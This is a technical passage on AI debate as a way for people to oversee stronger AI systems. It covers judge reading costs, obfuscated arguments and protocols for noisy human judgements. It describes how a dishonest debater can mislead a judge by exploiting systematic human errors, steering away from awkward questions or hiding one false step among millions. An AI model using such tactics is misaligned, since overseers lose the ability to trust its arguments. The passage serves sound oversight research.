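If Bob misses the error, Alice wins, and the judge has no way of noticing. If Bob is a copy of the same model, he may well overlook the same mistakes as Alice. The guarantee holds only if an honest opponent can find the error, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having one. They object that debate requires two AI models of equal ability, suitable incentives, and at least one model that tells the truth.

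The objection about ability is weaker against doubly-efficient debate than against the 2018 version, because an honest debater with limited time can beat a much more powerful liar. Honesty is also a winning strategy under the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, so a debater trained to win has an incentive to be honest. But the debater may not find that strategy during training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes "exploration guarantees" and good human input among the things that debate still needs.

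The answer at the checked place also has to be correct. These theorems define the right verdict as the one a person would reach by judging every step. If people consistently misread a clause, the debate will reproduce their mistake, and a debater who reads it correctly can lose. If people misjudged one sentence in a thousand, a contract with 12,000 sentences would contain about 12 that they misjudge, and a dishonest Bob would need to find only one that Alice has read correctly. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) discusses such errors as a weak point of debate. Noisy answers, where people disagree with one another or with themselves, are a separate problem and require more queries.

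The judge must then base the verdict on that check. If Bob shows that Alice misread page 461, he should win, however persuasive she was about clause 14.2. Irving and colleagues warned that human judges may find this unnatural, because people weigh all the arguments in ordinary debates. When Barnes and colleagues let debaters argue freely, the dishonest ones ignored awkward questions and steered the discussion elsewhere. Results were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The team switched to a format in which the debaters pick one disputed claim, argue only about that, and repeat the process. The judge's view of the last and narrowest claim decides the whole debate.

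Finally, a person must be able, in principle, to check the entire argument one step at a time. An AI might rely on patterns that it absorbed from its training data and couldn't easily explain. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that a human-checkable version should usually exist, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both forms of computation, and one should be able to simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can be huge. If it cubes the number of steps, an argument that takes an AI 1,000 steps becomes one with a billion. The judge still checks only one step, but Alice has to write out all billion and Bob has to search them for the mistake.

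The debaters could try to save work by expanding a step only when Bob disputes it. If each of Alice's 1,000 steps expands into 1,000 smaller ones and Bob disputes one step, she would write 2,000 entries instead of a million. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that this can fail because Alice may fill her argument with claims that neither debater can verify. Bob may then know that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong without knowing which one to dispute.

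## How verification power grows with the number of bits read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines a measure of how much a judge must read, called *debate query complexity*. For a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits, it is the smallest number of bits the judge must be allowed to read, from the input and transcript combined, for the honest debater to always be able to force the right verdict. The judge can use each bit to decide where to look next, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

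The paper's formal definition mistakenly describes the input as known to the judge but not to the debaters. In a later remark, both debaters see it. The proofs work only if they do, because a debater who hadn't seen the input couldn't write out a computation on it or find a mistake in one.

### Twenty-six bits for a million votes

Suppose 2²⁰ (1,048,576) people have voted yes or no on a proposal. Alice says it failed, and Bob says more than half voted yes.

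A *circuit* can compute the answer. It is made of *gates*, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Five gates make an adder, which takes three bits and outputs their sum as a two-digit binary number. Each adder replaces three bits with two, so about a million adders turn the ballots into a total. A few more gates compare the total with half the number of ballots, bringing the circuit's size to about 5.2 million gates.

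The debaters use the protocol in which Alice writes out every step, and here each step is a gate:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output, he says, doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own final output is "yes", he can name the final gate instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, Alice's output for it and its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if that output is wrong for that type of gate, or if he named the final gate and Alice wrote "yes" there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

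If the proposal failed, Alice can write the true outputs and Bob will find no error. If it passed, she must either end with "yes" or make a mistake. If she makes a mistake, Bob names her first wrong output, as he did in the prime-counting dispute.

A 23-bit number can identify any one of 8.4 million gates, which is more than enough here. The judge reads those 23 bits and three more, for a total of 26. In general, the judge needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, with the logarithm rounded up.

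Each further bit therefore doubles the size of the circuit that the judge can supervise. For an input of 2²⁰ bits, the judge must read 43 bits to supervise a circuit with *n*² gates and 63 bits for one with *n*³ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but this is about right only when the circuit is roughly as large as the input. Harder problems take some multiple of 20.

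### How many of those bits are facts

Of the 26 bits, 23 are Bob's pointer, one is Alice's output for the disputed gate, and two are the gate's inputs. Those inputs are ballots only if the gate takes them directly from the ballots. If Bob disputes a later gate, both inputs are outputs Alice wrote down, so the judge reaches a verdict without seeing any ballots.

A small change to the protocol reduces the maximum number of ballots the judge reads from two to one. Alice first copies out all the ballots, and her gates use the copies. Bob can dispute either a copy or a gate. If he disputes a copy, the judge compares it with the real ballot. Alice now writes about 6.3 million entries, and 23 binary digits are still enough to number them.

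With 2³⁰ voters (about a billion), the pointer grows from 23 binary digits to 33, but the judge's access budget stays at no more than one ballot. The logarithm in these results describes the length of the pointer.

A person can usually read an address faster than they can find the item it points to. Twenty-three binary digits make a seven-digit decimal number, which takes a second or two to read, while finding the right ballot in a warehouse could take an hour.

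### A much shorter debate

Alice had to write millions of entries so that the judge could read just 26 bits. For some questions, though, the debaters need only a few words.

Suppose a company has 1,024 offices with 1,024 employees each, and a record for each employee shows whether they have first-aid training. The question is whether every office has someone with the training. Alice says no and names an office where she says nobody is trained. Bob names an employee there who he says is trained. The judge looks up that employee's record and rules for Bob if it confirms the training. Naming the office takes 10 bits, naming the employee takes another 10, and the record is one bit, so the judge reads 21 bits.

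This works because the question has a shallow circuit. The *depth* of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the final output. Ten layers of OR gates can compute whether anyone in an office is trained, and ten layers of AND gates can combine the results for all the offices, for a total depth of 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that depth + 1 bits are always enough for a circuit of AND and OR gates. They adapt a game that Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson used to study circuit depth. The debaters start at the final gate and work back towards the circuit's input. At an AND gate, the debater who says the output is 0 chooses one of the gate's inputs that they claim is 0. At an OR gate, the debater who says the output is 1 chooses one that they claim is 1. They end at a single bit of the circuit's input, which the judge checks.

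For deep circuits, the judge reads far fewer bits when every gate is written out than with the depth method. If a circuit has *n*² gates and a depth of *n*, then for an input of 2²⁰ bits the judge reads 43 bits when every gate is written out, compared with more than a million with the depth method.

### Why the judge can't read fewer

For the first-aid question, 21 bits is the exact minimum. The judge always looks at the same position first. The second position can depend on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, so there are two possibilities. There are four possibilities for the third, eight for the fourth, and so on. A judge who reads 20 bits can therefore reach at most

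1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575

positions, counting every possible debate. The company has one more employee than that, so there is someone whose record the judge will never open, whatever Alice and Bob say.

Suppose nobody else in that person's office is trained, and every other office has someone who is. The right answer then depends on whether that person is trained, but their record can't affect the verdict. As with the hidden coin, the same debater can force a win in both cases, and is wrong in one of them.

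More generally, a judge who reads *k* bits can reach at most 2ᵏ − 1 positions. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach them all, so *k* must be greater than log *n*. The vote count depends on every ballot, so the judge needs to read between 21 and 26 bits.

Letting the judge toss coins barely lowers this minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who may toss coins and be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log *n* − 3 bits. Their proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and share a transcript, like the two contracts that differed by a word on page 461. For any given sequence of coin tosses, a judge who reads fewer than log *n* − 3 bits can reach less than an eighth of the input. The judge therefore gives both inputs the same verdict in at least seven-eighths of the pairs, and is wrong about one input in each. The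 average error rate is then at least 7/16, or about 44%, which is more than the third allowed.

For the first-aid question, coin tosses could therefore save at most four of the 21 bits. They might save more on harder questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a coin-tossing judge needs *q* bits, a judge without coins needs at most about *q* + log *n* + 10, where *n* is the combined length of the input and the transcript. This bound allows a saving of roughly log *n* bits.

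### From no bits to nearly all of them

The table shows what a judge can decide with different numbers of bits, if both debaters play perfectly.

| Bits the judge may read | What the judge can decide | Example with an input of 2²⁰ bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only questions with the same answer for every input | None that depend on the input |
| A fixed number *k* | Only questions that depend on at most 2ᵏ − 1 input bits | With 10 bits, at most 1,023 input bits matter |
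| Just over log *n* | Some questions that depend on the whole input | The first-aid question, with 21 bits |
| A fixed multiple of log *n* | Exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly | A circuit with *n*³ gates, with 63 bits |
| About *n* − log *n* | Almost all yes-or-no functions | About 1,048,556 bits |

The fourth row is the paper's main theorem. *PSPACE/poly* is PSPACE plus *advice*, a polynomial-length string that is the same for all inputs of a given size. The theorem needs advice because debate query complexity allows a different judge for each input size, and no single procedure has to produce them all.

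Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that logarithmically many bits are enough for these problems by starting with the 2018 debate for PSPACE, in which the judge may have to read everything. Alice then writes out the original judge's computation, Bob points to an error in it, and a new judge checks only that place. The original computation has polynomial size, so the logarithm of its size is at most a fixed multiple of log *n*.

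They also prove that a judge who reads so few bits can't decide anything outside PSPACE/poly. Across all possible sequences of bits, a judge who reads *a* log *n* bits could look at fewer than *n*ᵃ positions. The debaters can leave out every round the judge could never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. If an honest debater's next statement depends on a missing reply, the debater imagines one and continues. A polynomial-size table of where the judge looks next after each possible sequence of bits serves as the advice that PSPACE/poly allows.

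Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmically many bits are still enough when an honest debater has limited time, as in doubly-efficient debate.

The last row comes from a counting argument rather than from their paper. A judge's rule is a choice of which positions to read and which verdicts to give. A judge who reads *k* bits has at most 2ᵏ − 1 positions to choose and 2ᵏ verdicts. After the debaters leave out the unread rounds, at most 2ᵏ rounds remain, with one bit from each debater. Each position is therefore one of at most *n* + 2ᵏ⁺¹ places. When 2ᵏ is at least *n*, there are at most 3 × 2ᵏ places, so fewer than *k* + 2 bits specify each position. Describing the whole rule and the number of rounds takes fewer than (*k* + 3) × 2ᵏ bits once *k* is at least 4.

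The rule and the number of rounds determine which function the debate decides. Describing an arbitrary function of *n* bits takes 2ⁿ bits, one for the answer to each possible input. If (*k* + 3) × 2ᵏ is much smaller than 2ⁿ, the rules can cover only a tiny fraction of the functions. So for most functions, *k* must be at least about *n* − log *n*.

This is also nearly enough. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that every function of *n* bits has a circuit with about 2ⁿ/*n* gates. With the method of writing out every gate, the judge then reads about *n* − log *n* + 3 bits. For almost all functions of 2²⁰ bits, a debate would reduce the judge's reading by only about 20 bits.

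These functions have no pattern to shorten their description, so even stating the question requires listing 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ answers. The questions people ask computers are very unusual by this standard, and many belong in the rows with logarithmically many bits.

### Can anyone prove that a debate needs more?

A judge needs to read only a few bits more than log *n* to decide parity, which is whether an *n*-bit input has an odd number of 1s. It would be useful to know of a problem in P that requires reading many more, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained in February 2026 why it might be hard to prove that any problem in P does.

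Suppose somebody proved that a particular problem needs at least log *n* + 6 bits. Writing out a circuit takes log(size) + 3 bits, so log(size) would be at least log *n* + 3, and every circuit for the problem would need at least 8*n* gates. At the time, the best known lower bound for an explicitly described problem was about 5*n* gates, and it applied only to circuits without XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ.

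When all types of two-input gates are allowed, the best proven lower bound was lower still. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3*n* in 1984. *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function*, by Find, Golovnev and colleagues, raised it by *n*/86, and *3.1n − o(n) circuit lower bounds for explicit functions*, by Li and Yang (2022), raised it to about 3.1*n*. Proving that a debate judge must read at least log *n* + 6 bits would have implied a stronger circuit bound than any of these.

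This changed on November 24, 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-written proof about the speed of matrix multiplication. Part of the proof concerns *element distinctness*, the question of whether all the items in a list are different. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this part implies a lower bound for ordinary circuits that grows faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. All earlier bounds for problems of this kind were linear, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026).

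OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a different kind of network. The auditing site Go Check Yourself supplied the missing step to ordinary circuits and checked it with the proof checker Lean (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). These circuits need at least on the order of *n*(log *n*)ᶜ gates, for some fixed *c* greater than 0.

For long enough inputs, the new bound is more than 8*n*. A proof that some problem needs log *n* + 6 bits would therefore no longer set a record for circuits by itself. A new record would require a proof that some problem needs more than about log *n* + *c* log log *n* bits. The proof of the new bound gives no value for *c*, so nobody can yet say how long an input has to be before the bound passes 8*n*.

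The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the same week concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, so they don't bear on this question.

The new bound doesn't make element distinctness hard to debate either. Suppose a list has 32,768 numbers of 30 binary digits each, or 983,040 bits in total. Alice says that two of the numbers are equal and names them, using 15 bits for each. Bob uses five bits to name a digit where he says they differ. The judge reads that digit in both numbers and has the answer after a total of 37 bits.

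The debaters can reduce this further by combining the two methods. After Alice and Bob have named their numbers and digit, Alice writes a circuit that looks up the two digits and compares them. A simple version has about 3.05 million gates, so Bob can point to an error with 22 bits and the judge reads 25 bits in total. For lists of this kind, the lookup circuit has fewer than 4*n* gates unless the list is very short, so the total stays below log *n* + 6.

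A circuit that answers the original question has to handle every pair of numbers that might be equal, while the lookup circuit has to handle only the pair Alice names, because she has already done the searching. The lookup circuit can therefore be much smaller, so a large lower bound on circuits doesn't automatically give a large lower bound on debates.

### A fixed number of bits from the debate

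A much older result seems to contradict the logarithmic minimum. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995, first presented at a conference in 1993), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagine a voter who has time to hear only a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the judge reads only a fixed number of bits of the debate, however large the problem, and usually picks the right winner.

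The two results count different things. In the 1995 model, the judge reads the whole input, but only the bits it reads from the debate count. Coin tosses determine where the judge looks, so it has no pointer to read. Choosing a random place in a long debate still takes logarithmically many tosses, so the logarithm appears in the number of coin tosses instead of the number of bits read. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* explains that using substantially fewer tosses would lead to a much faster algorithm for some very hard problems.

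A judge who reads random bits can catch a small lie because the debaters write in an *error-correcting code*, which spreads every part of a message over many places. One of the codes that Condon and colleagues use has a bit for every possible selection of the message's bits, recording whether that selection contains an odd number of 1s. The encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly half of their bits, so reading ten random bits would tell them apart 1,023 times out of 1,024. The length of the encoding grows exponentially with the length of the message, so Condon and colleagues apply this code only to small pieces and use a code based on polynomials for the whole message.

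The protocol also has to stop a losing debater from stalling or contradicting itself. It treats the problem as a game in which the debaters take turns choosing moves. In each round, a debater restates its earlier moves and replies to the opponent's. The judge first looks at the last statement from each side. If these don't contain a finished game, the judge picks an earlier round at random and checks whether the statements there are consistent with the final ones. For a game of 1,000 moves spread over 20,003 rounds, a debater defending a false claim succeeds less than 10% of the time.

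At this point, the judge reads only a fixed number of statements, but each can be long. To reduce the judge's reading to a fixed number of bits, the debaters encode their statements, and the debater defending the claim adds a final proof. This proof shows that a judge who had read the chosen statements in full would have accepted them, or that the opponent encoded a statement badly. The judge can check it by reading a few random places.

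This restating makes the debate very long. Drucker estimates that even with modern components, this approach increases the length at least cubically, so a problem a million symbols long could require a debate of around 10¹⁸ bits. His 2011 construction keeps the length close to the size of the original judge's circuit, apart from logarithmic factors. Its debaters use a method that lets two people communicate correctly even if an adversary corrupts nearly an eighth of the bits they send.

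Both ways of counting assume the judge can go straight to any place in the debate. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, study judges who must read from the beginning. With a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, such a judge can still check a debate about any problem in P. But a judge who must read in order saves no reading time, which is what matters if the judge is a busy person.

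Error-correcting codes also don't reduce the number of raw facts a judge has to check. Debaters can encode what they write, but the company's training records are not encoded, so changing one employee's record changes only one bit. The judge in the 1995 model avoids this problem by reading every record.

Suppose those records also count toward what the judge reads, and coin tosses alone determine where the judge looks. By the argument about two contracts with one transcript, a judge who is wrong at most a third of the time must open each record with a probability of at least one third. These probabilities are the same in every debate, because nothing the debaters write can affect where the judge looks. The judge must therefore open at least a third of the records on average, about 350,000. A judge who first reads the debaters' 20-bit pointer has to open only one record.

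## How the number of checks grows when flaws are hard to find or judgements are noisy

A debater's pointer saves the judge work only if the debater knows where to point. Bob can name the employee whose record settles the first-aid question because he can search all the records. In a long argument, he may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. The judge's check may also be inconclusive, because people often disagree about whether a single step is correct.

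One check may not be enough when flaws are hard to find or judgements are noisy. The number of extra checks the debate needs depends mostly on how easily small errors in the steps can overturn the conclusion.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and only a few wrong steps, among so many steps that a search is unlikely to find one. Both debaters know the argument contains a mistake but not where it is, so Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

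Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that isn't prime but that nobody has factored. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible values of its smallest factor into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. A quick standard test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her two claims is false. But if he could always tell which one, about 1,024 rounds of halving would give him the factor, and nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time.

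Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge. Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find the factor proves nothing. Their general recipe is more troubling. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

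- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can support each claim with two more in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After 20 rounds, she has about a million claims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which.

Barnes and Christiano had seen people argue like this in their physics debates and thought it was possible for every physics question they had been studying. A rule against long, delicate arguments wouldn't solve the problem, because honest arguments can be long and delicate too. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments, which reached 20 to 30 claims and were still far from complete. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent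 says of an obfuscated one. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, they will probably all be correct.

Experts can have trouble pointing out a flaw because they often know things for reasons they can't easily explain. A physicist who has worked on similar problems for years may see at once that an answer is wrong. But she can't tell from intuition alone which of 200 unfamiliar steps contains the error, and she may not be able to convince a layperson to give her intuition any weight.

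Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find its flaws. That requires the argument to be either short or so robust that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one to continue with and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses points if she is wrong. They repeat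 this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice cannot do better than picking one at random. It will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she splits that sub-claim in the same way, his next error will be about a hundredth of a point. Obfuscation therefore gives her almost no advantage.

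The same trick can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and requires all 100 of its sub-claims to be true. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that her claim is certainly false, but his probability for each sub-claim is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice has no large error to expose.

Honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. For the argument above, ρ is 100. The paper's first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version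 appeared in July 2026.

According to the corrected theorem, an honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument and *d* levels of sub-claims can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If Alice is wrong on some questions, Bob can limit her average score to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions she gets right. With ρ = 4 and five levels, always telling the truth is worth only 1/4,096 of a point more than always lying, while the last round alone can be worth up to a full point. Developers would have to run on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal.

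Alice needs a stable argument to win when she is right, but Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. An unstable argument for a true claim also tends to lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as erring on the side of safety.

This Bob may be hard to produce, though. The size of his strategy includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has during a real debate. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to find him through training. He is also tailored to one Alice, so they would have to update him several times whenever she changes.

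The first full trial with language models suggests that this is difficult. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with the protocol on long-text reasoning problems that have checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### How fragile is an argument?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li and colleagues, keeps the idea of stability but replaces Bob's probabilities with a random draw. Its protocol relies on the fact that the smallest ρ for which an argument is ρ-stable equals the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists already used to study how many bits an algorithm has to read.

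Suppose Alice has given an answer for each sub-claim, and everyone has agreed on a rule that turns those answers into a conclusion. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers reverses the conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have under this limit.

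If we put weights on the sub-claims instead, so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1, the smallest possible total weight is also ρ. This follows from a standard result about linear programs (problems of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints). The second version is more useful in a debate because Bob can use its weights to decide where to look.

Three examples show how much ρ can vary.

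Alice says that 60 of the 90 published papers on a statistical method support it, and concludes that most do. Her conclusion is wrong only if at least 15 of those 60 don't support it, which would leave 45, exactly half. If each of the 60 papers has a weight of 1/15, every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight is 60/15, so ρ = 4.

Alice says that 50 of 99 papers, a bare majority, support the method. A single mistake among the 50 would overturn the majority, so each of those papers needs a weight of 1, and ρ = 50.

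If a conclusion requires all *n* steps of a chain to be correct, each step is a sensitive block by itself, and ρ = *n*. For example, Alice's claim that none of the contract's 500 pages allows a price increase has ρ = 500.

The value of ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she says that a chain of 500 steps fails because step 461 is wrong, her conclusion depends on that step alone and ρ = 1.

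The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the method is acceptable only if most papers support it and its software lacks a particular bug. Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support it and that the software doesn't have the bug. The claim about the bug gets a weight of 1 and the claim about each of the 60 papers gets 1/15, so ρ = 5. Bob should then check for the bug one time in five. If he chose uniformly among the 61 claims, he would check for it less than 2% of the time.

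Alice can often make an argument more robust by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough overlapping tests that the case for the code doesn't rest on any one of them. A mathematical proof is harder to make robust this way, because one bad step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in a language such as Lean and use debate for the rest.

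### Letting chance pick the sub-claim

In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, everyone agrees in advance on the combining rule, the number of levels *d* and a limit on ρ. Alice states her answer to the main question, and the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and gives an answer for each. If her answers don't imply the answer she is defending, she loses.
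2. Bob solves the linear program to find ρ. If it is over the limit, Alice loses.
3. Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights from the linear program.
4. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-claim, and they return to the first step.
5. After *d* levels, a person judges the single claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins otherwise.

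Bob needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. If Alice has obfuscated her argument, this is much easier than working out which sub-claim is false. The final check is random, but it is more likely to fall where a mistake would matter most.

An honest Alice always wins if she can find a breakdown under the limit and answer all the sub-claims in it. If her main answer is false, her wrong answers at the first level must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a sub-claim she answered wrongly.

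Alice then has another false answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. The chance that the debate reaches a final claim she has answered wrongly is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/1,024. One debate will usually miss the lie, but the judge can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. After 2,357 debates, the chance of catching her is at least 90%.

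That is a lot of debates, but the full argument could have 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, final claims. Sampling works because a false conclusion at the top requires many mistakes below, so Alice can't base her lie on a single hidden flaw. If each claim rests on 60 of 90 sub-claims, and at least 15 of those 60 must be wrong whenever the claim is false, then at least 15⁵ = 759,375 final claims are wrong.

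This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, and this holds for each question separately rather than on average. But the protocol has the same main weakness, which is that Alice loses if the only argument she can find for a true claim is too fragile.

### Who has to make the checks?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is an oracle. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker who sees the whole argument and can ask about any final claim. If every split in the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker may be wrong with probability at most ε whether the conclusion is true or false, the checker needs at least

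(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

queries.

The proof resembles the one about two contracts and one transcript. It starts with an argument whose conclusion is true. The argument's sensitive blocks of final claims are spread out so evenly that, however the checker chooses which *m* claims to ask about, there is some block it has at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of asking about. Reversing the correct answers in that block makes the conclusion false. If Alice argues exactly as before, the checker can't tell the two cases apart unless it asks about a claim in the block.

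A checker who is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time must accept the true conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε. These two probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so *m*/ρᵈ must be at least 1 − 2ε.

The table compares this minimum with the number of debates that would be enough in the protocol, for five levels and an error rate of at most 10%.

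| What each claim rests on | ρ | Minimum number of queries | Debates that are enough | Final claims in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 papers agree | 4 | 820 | 2,357 | 5.9 billion |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 250 million | 720 million | 9.5 billion |
| All 90 steps hold | 90 | 4.7 billion | 13.6 billion | 5.9 billion |

In the last row, sampling is worse than checking everything once, because random draws keep returning to claims that somebody has already checked.

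The minimum counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, but Bob's take no human time. In the first row, Bob could go through the 2,357 debates himself and call in the judge only when he expects a person to disagree with Alice's final answer. The judge would then make only one check, even though finding a flaw would still take at least the minimum number of queries in total.

If Bob has time to examine the whole argument, he doesn't need the sensitivity test either. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would then take one query to a person but about *q*ᵈ time, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

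Whether predicting every judgement is feasible depends on the size of the argument and the price of computing. An argument with five levels and a chain of 90 steps at each level has 5.9 billion final claims. If predicting one judgement takes a tenth of a second, predicting them all would take about 19 years on one machine or a week on a thousand. With two levels, there are only 8,100 final claims, which would take one machine about 14 minutes. With ten levels, predicting every judgement would be far from feasible.

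The lower bound also assumes that the answers to the final claims are unrelated and that nobody can predict them from a deeper understanding of how people judge. In practice, Bob might know that Alice's sources are often unreliable on one topic and search there first. Li and colleagues conclude that any protocol for more fragile arguments will have to use this kind of knowledge, but they leave open how.

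### When people disagree about a step

So far, we have treated a person's answer to the final question as fixed. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses a *stochastic oracle*, which answers each question yes or no with some fixed probability.

Alice then has to estimate how likely people are to answer yes. In the literature review on caffeine and learning, she might leave out a study and estimate that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people the question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

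If Bob doesn't object, the debaters settle the step with a random draw that comes out "yes" with the probability Alice stated. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If Alice said 0.75, the step counts as a yes when the result is 0.75 or less. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so neither can rig the draw. They carry on until Bob objects or they reach the last step, which gives the verdict.

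The main danger is that tiny errors add up. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 steps to go right, and each is certain to. If Alice instead gives each step a 99.9% chance, no single figure looks unreasonable, but the chance that all 1,000 go right falls to about 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a *Lipschitz constant*, K. If each answer's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final verdict changes by at most K times that amount. K is about 1 when the verdict repeats one person's ruling, and about 1,000 for the chain of 1,000 steps. Like ρ, K measures sensitivity, but to shifts in the answers' probabilities rather than to wrong sub-claims.

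Their Theorem 6.2 shows that the judge needs O(K²) queries however long the argument is, so for a robust argument with a fixed K the number of queries is constant, as it is when people always agree. The theorem also shows that an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking a majority vote raises this to roughly 99%.

The O(K²) hides a very large constant, however. The published protocol sets a precision parameter D to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192 × D² × log 100 answers. The proof uses natural logarithms, so for K = 1 this is

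192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

The judge looks at only one piece of evidence, a single study, so the access budget is still one. But the judge needs about 20 million human judgements of that study, all answering the same question. This rises to about 80 million for K = 2 and about 2 billion for K = 10.

The number of queries is so high because the judge must measure opinion very precisely. With K = 1, Alice loses if her figure differs from the measured share by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. By comparison, a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, which is why the number of queries grows with the square of K.

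Much of the constant comes from how the proof is written. It uses a loose version of a standard bound on sampling error, and Hoeffding's inequality, which is tighter here, gives the same guarantee with 3.3 million answers. The proof also uses more precision than the honest debater needs to have an advantage. If D is 30K instead of 150K, the same reasoning still gives an honest debater at least a 57% chance of winning, and the number of answers for K = 1 falls to about 133,000, which is still far too many people to ask about one study in one training example.

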